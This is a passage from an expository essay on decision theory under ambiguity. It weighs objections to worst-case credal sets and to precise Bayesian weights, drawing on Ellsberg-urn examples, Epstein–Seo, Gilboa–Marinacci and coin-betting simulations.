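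Their framework also gives the weights a meaning in terms of bets. A ticket that pays 1 if the share of red draws eventually stays between two limits is worth the total weight of the parameters whose intervals lie between those limits. This works even if the intervals overlap. If A* has a weight of 0.6 and C* has a weight of 0.4, a ticket on the range from 0.85 to 0.95 is worth 0.6, and a ticket on the range from 0 to 1 is worth 1 because it also includes the weight of C*. Nobody could settle such a bet exactly, since it depends on infinitely many draws, but an agent can approximate it with long sequences.

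The agent may never learn the parameter, however much data it has. Epstein and Seo describe a policy maker who studies many markets, each with two potential firms. In a fraction η of the markets, either both firms or neither can enter in equilibrium, and nobody understands which outcome the firms will reach. In the other markets, neither enters. If both firms enter in 30% of the markets, η must be at least 0.3, but more such data will not show whether it is 0.4 or 0.9. Economists call such a parameter partially identified. An agent can still have low maximin regret in these cases, because that doesn't require singling out one true hypothesis.

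### Does the worst case confuse belief with caution?

Gilboa and Schmeidler reject full independence, and supporters of an unweighted set over A and B reject weak orthogonal independence. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, defend Savage and reject uncertainty aversion as an axiom for rational agents. They argue that a set of priors is not a belief in the usual sense, because the agent's payoffs, as well as the facts, can affect what it does with new information.

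The example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws a ball, and the agent can first pay 3 to receive 10 if it is yellow. If the ball turns out not to be yellow, the agent bets on black or red, and a correct bet pays 10.

| Plan | Guaranteed expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Pay 3, then bet on red | 3.67 |
| Pay 3, then bet on black | 0.33 |
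| Don't pay, then bet on red | 0 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 3.33 |

The best plan is to pay and then bet on red, but an agent that hasn't paid should bet on black. Once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, its remaining options are the same in both cases. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that the agent lets an irrelevant sunk cost affect its choice. One proposed update rule produces the right bets by discarding every distribution that gives red a probability below 1/6. It does this only if the agent has paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent has learned the same fact either way and has no reason to interpret it differently.

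In the agent's defence, its choice depends on the 10 it would have received for yellow, not on the 3 it paid. If it had paid 3 and received nothing in return, it would still bet on black. The probability of "red or yellow" is exactly two thirds, so an agent with a payoff on yellow can remove all uncertainty about its chance of winning by betting on red. An agent that follows the whole plan gets a higher guarantee than one that reconsiders halfway through. This justifies the choice, but it also means that the updated set represents more than belief.

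In an example from Epstein and Seo, an agent knows only that the probability of an outcome is between 0 and 0.4 in each case, and wants to minimize the worst-case expected squared error of its prediction. It predicts 0.4 for a single case, but its prediction for the share of cases with that outcome approaches 0.2 as the number of cases grows. An agent with a single exchangeable prior would give the same prediction for both. The worst-case agent's prediction is therefore a cautious choice for a particular task, not its estimate of the probability.

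Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that caution is reasonable when someone better informed might act against the agent. They suggest that people in Ellsberg's experiments misapply habits learned in such situations. But they would model the other person explicitly, with game theory, rather than build caution into the agent's preferences. The best reply is that game theory requires a description of the opponent. Convex hypotheses are useful when the agent can't supply one, as in the game where Alice and Bob each need a strategy outside the other's class.

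### Do precise weights claim too much?

The opposite objection is that an agent who assigns exact weights claims knowledge they don't have. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the same medical details into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The estimates ranged from 25% to 53% for a man and from 11% to 27% for a woman. A Bayesian who wants a single figure has to decide how much weight to give each calculator. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that good reasons for particular weights would convince other people too. They think that without such reasons, it is more rational to admit ignorance than to base important decisions on arbitrary weights.

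Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who defend Bayesian methods, concede part of this in *Rejoinder* (2009), their reply to critics, where they say that the Bayesian method doesn't answer what makes beliefs reasonable.

The best defence of precise weights is practical, because an agent that refuses to supply them may learn too slowly. Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, simulate agents that bet on a coin whose bias is fixed but unknown. For a random price δ between 0 and 1, a bet on heads gains 1 − δ if the coin lands heads and loses δ if it lands tails. A bet on tails has the opposite payoffs, and an agent may also abstain. If the probability of heads is p, a bet on heads has an expected value of p − δ and a bet on tails has an expected value of δ − p. An agent with a single prior can therefore nearly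 always find a bet worth taking, while an agent that judges each bet by its lowest expected value over a range for p abstains whenever δ lies inside that range.

In earlier simulations of coin tosses, agents with wider credal sets learned more slowly and made worse decisions than a Bayesian with a uniform prior. Radzvilas and colleagues found that replacing the usual update with one based on Dempster and Shafer's theory does not remove this disadvantage. But the simulations favour the Bayesian, because the coin's bias is the same on every toss and the uniform prior covers all possible biases. They show that caution can be a disadvantage when the agent's models are right, but they don't test what happens when every model is wrong.

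The objection to precise weights also depends on what the prior has to cover. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that statisticians usually put priors on a limited set of parameters, whereas economists often assume a prior over complete descriptions of everything that might matter. The second kind of prior is much harder to justify. An infra-Bayesian mixture can put weights on a short list of hypotheses and use credal sets for the remaining detail, so the agent needs far less knowledge than it would to form a prior over complete descriptions.

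The weights on that short list often don't need to be exact, either. Any weight above 4/9 for A* leads to the same first bet, and evidence eventually corrects a poor choice of weights if the class is learnable. The agent can't rely on that correction when there are traps. In the earlier example of an irrevocable switch, whoever gives the favourable model a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.7 decides whether the agent switches, possibly without any evidence that favours one number over the other.
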